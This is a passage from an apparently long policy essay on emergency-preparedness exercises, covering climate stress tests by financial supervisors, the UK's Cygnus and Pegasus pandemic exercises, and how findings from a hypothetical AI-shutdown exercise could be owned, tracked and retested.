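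In other respects, the PRA softened its demands after the consultation. Firms still have to understand the uncertainty in their data but no longer have to quantify it. When data are missing, they can use an appropriate estimate instead of a deliberately cautious one, as long as they keep its limits in mind. For long horizons, they can rely more on narrative and less on precise figures. *Nature* retracted the Kotz paper on the same day, which was a good reason to worry less about precision. But firms that can choose their own estimates and narratives can choose reassuring ones, so a lot depends on how hard supervisors question those choices.

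### Raising capital before anyone can measure the risk

The economists Hugues Chenet, Josh Ryan-Collins and Frank van Lerven argue in *Finance, climate-change and radical uncertainty* (2021) that supervisors should have done much more without waiting for better measurements. If climate risk is too uncertain to measure, they argue, a policy of measuring it first will delay action until the damage is done. They want financial authorities to take precautions now, using tools such as capital requirements to steer lending away from clearly harmful activities.

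A bank making a £100 million loan to a coal mine might have to hold capital worth 10% of the loan's risk-weighted amount. At a risk weight of 100%, it would need £10 million, and raising the weight to 150% would increase that to £15 million. If capital costs the bank eight percentage points a year more than deposits, the extra £5 million would cost £400,000 a year, or 0.4% of the loan, which a profitable mine could easily pay. If the regulator instead required the bank to fund the whole loan with capital, as some campaigners want for new fossil-fuel lending, the extra cost would be £7.2 million a year, and the bank would probably refuse to lend.

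Supervisors answer that capital exists to absorb a bank's losses, so a requirement that doesn't reflect the risk of loss would punish some sound borrowers. A mine that can't get a bank loan may instead borrow from a private fund, which supervisors can't monitor as closely. Supervisors also doubt that they have the authority to make climate policy. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in January 2023 that the Fed was not and would not be a "climate policymaker", because elected politicians should decide such questions. When 20 respondents wanted the PRA to consider how firms contribute to climate change as well as how climate change affects them, it replied that its job was to keep firms safe and protect insurance policyholders.

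The PRA's position is between the two. It requires banks to include climate risks in their own assessments of how much capital they need, but does not impose a standard surcharge. Insurers that think markets underprice those risks may allow for the underpricing in their own assessments.

The supervisors have the better case on capital, at least where the aim is to protect banks. A small surcharge would do little to change lending, and a large one would be a climate policy that no parliament had voted for. But the argument for precaution is harder to dismiss when a measure imposes little burden. For AI, tested backups and a clear legal power to disconnect a system would usually do more than extra capital.

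### When political support ends

The agency behind an exercise can also stop supporting work on its findings. The Federal Reserve ran its climate pilot in 2023, and that October it and two other US banking agencies issued principles for how large banks should manage climate risks. The Federal Reserve left the NGFS in January 2025, days before a new president took office. In October 2025, the three agencies withdrew the principles, arguing that their general risk management rules were enough.

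After American regulators withdrew their guidance, a bank that had discovered in the pilot that it lacked insurance records for its commercial properties no longer had specific guidance to collect them. In Europe, the ECB had written its demands into binding decisions, and it penalized ABANCA less than a month after the American withdrawal. Regulators can also reverse binding decisions, but doing so takes more effort than withdrawing guidance.

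An AI exercise could meet the same fate if a government decided that safety rules were holding back its AI industry. Organisers can reduce this danger by tying each finding to a duty that would remain after such a change in policy. For example, they could treat a hospital's slow recovery as an issue under existing emergency planning rules, which apply whether or not the government is worried about AI.

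### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, British ministers, officials, health services and local emergency planners spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The exercise report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were insufficient for the extreme demands of such a pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons.

Cygnus had therefore succeeded as an exercise, but most of the work on those lessons was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, partly because officials had moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit. The government did not publish the exercise report until October 2020, several months into the pandemic, so outsiders had little chance before then to ask whether officials had acted on the lessons.

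The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report, in July 2024, that the UK had been ill prepared and had planned for the wrong pandemic, influenza. Cygnus also assumed influenza, and it began when the imaginary disease had already spread widely, so it hardly tested whether the country could contain an outbreak. An AI exercise that always opened with the hospitals already cut off would likewise hardly test whether anyone could prevent that.

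The Inquiry recommended that governments hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise. A progress update from the UK Government (2025) covers both recommendations. The government did not replace its 2011 influenza strategy until 2026, about ten years after Cygnus showed that the country's plans were inadequate. The new *Pandemic preparedness strategy* calls the old one outdated.

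### Exercise Pegasus

The next big test, Exercise Pegasus, was the largest pandemic simulation in British history. It involved every government department, the devolved governments and local emergency planners, according to a ministerial statement reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2025). The exercise simulated an outbreak of an enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis.

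Participants played on three days, three weeks apart. A later statement on Parallel Parliament (2025) lists the phases as emergence on 18 September 2025, containment on 9 October and mitigation on 30 October. This was a clear improvement on Cygnus, because participants had to try to stop the disease before they dealt with its effects. The gaps between phases also gave officials time to look into what had gone wrong, which a single day of play doesn't allow.

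Baroness Anderson, the minister who answered questions on Exercise Pegasus in the House of Lords, said that each phase mobilised 6,000 professionals. She said the government wanted to know who was responsible for what and when, and "where there are holes that we need to fill" (Parallel Parliament, *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate*, 2026). That would be an excellent aim for an AI exercise too, though it would need far fewer than 6,000 people to find the first few holes.

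Some early findings from Pegasus went into the new pandemic strategy. National Health Executive, a trade publication, reports plans to expand stocks of laboratory chemicals, strengthen mass testing and contact tracing, and make important data available faster. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* puts investment in the strategy at about £1 billion. Pegasus doesn't deserve all the credit, since the strategy also draws on Covid-19 itself and on the Inquiry. Still, ministers used the findings within months, which compares well with Cygnus.

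Publication has been slower, with the full report due in winter 2026, more than a year after the third day of play. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*, and wants one report to cover all four. A separate report on the first three phases could have come out much earlier, because lessons about detecting an outbreak don't depend on how well officials manage the recovery.

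### Whether exercises improve real responses

People who run exercises tend to believe in them, so better evidence than their opinion is useful. Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed the published research in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* They found that participants generally reported knowing more and feeling more confident afterwards, and that exercises often revealed gaps in plans. They found much less evidence on whether organisations that had taken part in exercises did better in a real emergency.

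Participants' confidence is a poor measure of how much an exercise improved their readiness. Officials who rate their readiness at five out of ten before an exercise and eight afterwards may have learned a great deal, or they may just have enjoyed solving a problem that the organisers had made solvable. Performance in real emergencies is also hard to use as evidence, because emergencies are rare and the organisations that exercise most often may be better run in other ways.

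A government could get stronger evidence of whether AI exercises work by choosing at random who takes part first. Suppose that 20 of the 40 hospitals take part this year and the other 20 next year. Between the two rounds, inspectors visit all 40 unannounced and ask them to restore a copy of their patient records from backups. If the first group takes 14 hours on average and the second takes 20, the exercise probably saved about six hours. With only 40 hospitals, some of the gap could be due to chance, but the comparison would still be much more informative than a questionnaire.

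Cygnus suggests another reason why the evidence is thin. An exercise can find the right problems but have no effect on the next emergency because nobody fixed them. A study comparing participants with non-participants would then find no benefit, even though the exercise was sound.

### Who would own the findings

Britain assigns each type of emergency to a lead department. In Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), a minister explains that the Department of Health and Social Care leads on pandemics, from assessing the risk through to recovery. This makes it clear whom to blame, but it works less well if an AI system has to be disconnected from hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time, because the lead department can't give orders to other departments.

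The House of Lords National Resilience Committee found a similar problem across government. Its report *Are we ready?* (2026) describes dozens of committees, strategies and plans that mostly don't connect. The committee criticises existing plans for dealing with one emergency at a time instead of several at once, and it also thinks businesses still have only a marginal role in planning. Nine retailers sell about 94.5% of the food in British supermarkets, so a government that ran an exercise without them would have to guess how people would get food if card payments failed.

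Some proposals would have someone outside the departments check their work. A Lords committee recommended a government chief risk officer and a standing council of experts to provide independent challenge, as a member recalled in a debate on Parallel Parliament (2023). A witness to another committee, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, wanted someone outside the responsible department to oversee its work, and independent experts answerable to Parliament to scrutinise both the department and its overseer. But an outside checker with no budget can't fix problems, and a department that checks its own fixes has a reason to judge them generously. It seems best to give each finding to an owner with the money and staff to fix it, and to have someone else decide when it is fixed.

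For the invented shutdown, the list might look like this:

| Finding | Owner | Proof that the problem is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm took four hours | Technology ministry, with the provider | An unannounced test at night raises the alarm within two hours |
| The minister can only ask for a shutdown | Technology ministry | A law is in force, and a lawyer has checked it against the scenario |
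| Hospital records take 30 hours to restore | Health ministry | Ten hospitals chosen by inspectors do it within 12 hours |
| Plans need 80 technicians, but there are 20 | The prime minister's office | More technicians, and a signed agreement on which hospitals go first |

The last finding goes to the centre of government because no single hospital or ministry can settle who waits.

Gaps in legal authority may be the hardest to fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute relies on companies' goodwill even to see their models. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* summarises proposals from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for powers to obtain information from AI companies in a crisis, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. The think tank CNAS (2025) found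 that the US federal government's AI Action Plan left gaps in coverage and did not settle who has the authority to carry it out.

It is also unclear who in Britain would be responsible for acting on a finding about loss of control. In February 2026 an MP asked how the government coordinated its preparations for such scenarios. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that many experts took the possibility seriously and pointed to the AI Security Institute's research, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Research is useful, but an institute that studies models is not the obvious body to require hospitals to buy better backups.

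### Publishing progress and repeating the exercise

British politicians have plenty of reason to run such an exercise now. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI could tip into "a technology that creates significant harm" (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), which his office published on 30 November. He has promised to push for major safeguards before he hosts the G20 in November 2027. The Institute for Government, a think tank, has published its own list, *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026).

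Narayan, now the AI minister, has advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disables the first. The advice is sensible and easy to follow, but it hasn't been tested. The second account helps only if the two banks don't depend on the same failed supplier, and customers can't tell whether they do. An exercise could test for this, and the government could then tell banks to fix the dependency or tell the public what sort of second account would help.

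The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard that tracks progress on the Inquiry's recommendations. A similar page for AI exercises could list each finding with its owner, deadline and proof of progress. If publishing a finding would help attackers, the page could give only the owner and deadline, and a parliamentary committee could see the rest in private.

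The number of completed findings is a bad measure of progress. If an exercise produces 20 findings and the owners resolve 16, the dashboard will show 80%. But departments naturally finish the easy ones first, and the four that remain may include the legal power to order a shutdown. The dashboard should put overdue findings at the top and show what would go wrong if the emergency happened tomorrow.

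Three years between exercises is too long for AI, though it may suit pandemics. The government could retest each failure when the owner reports that it is fixed, without repeating the whole exercise, and run a new full scenario every year, or sooner if AI systems acquire an ability that the last scenario ruled out. The new scenario should keep the same measures but change the story, because otherwise detection time could fall from four hours to two just because the players recognise last year's script.
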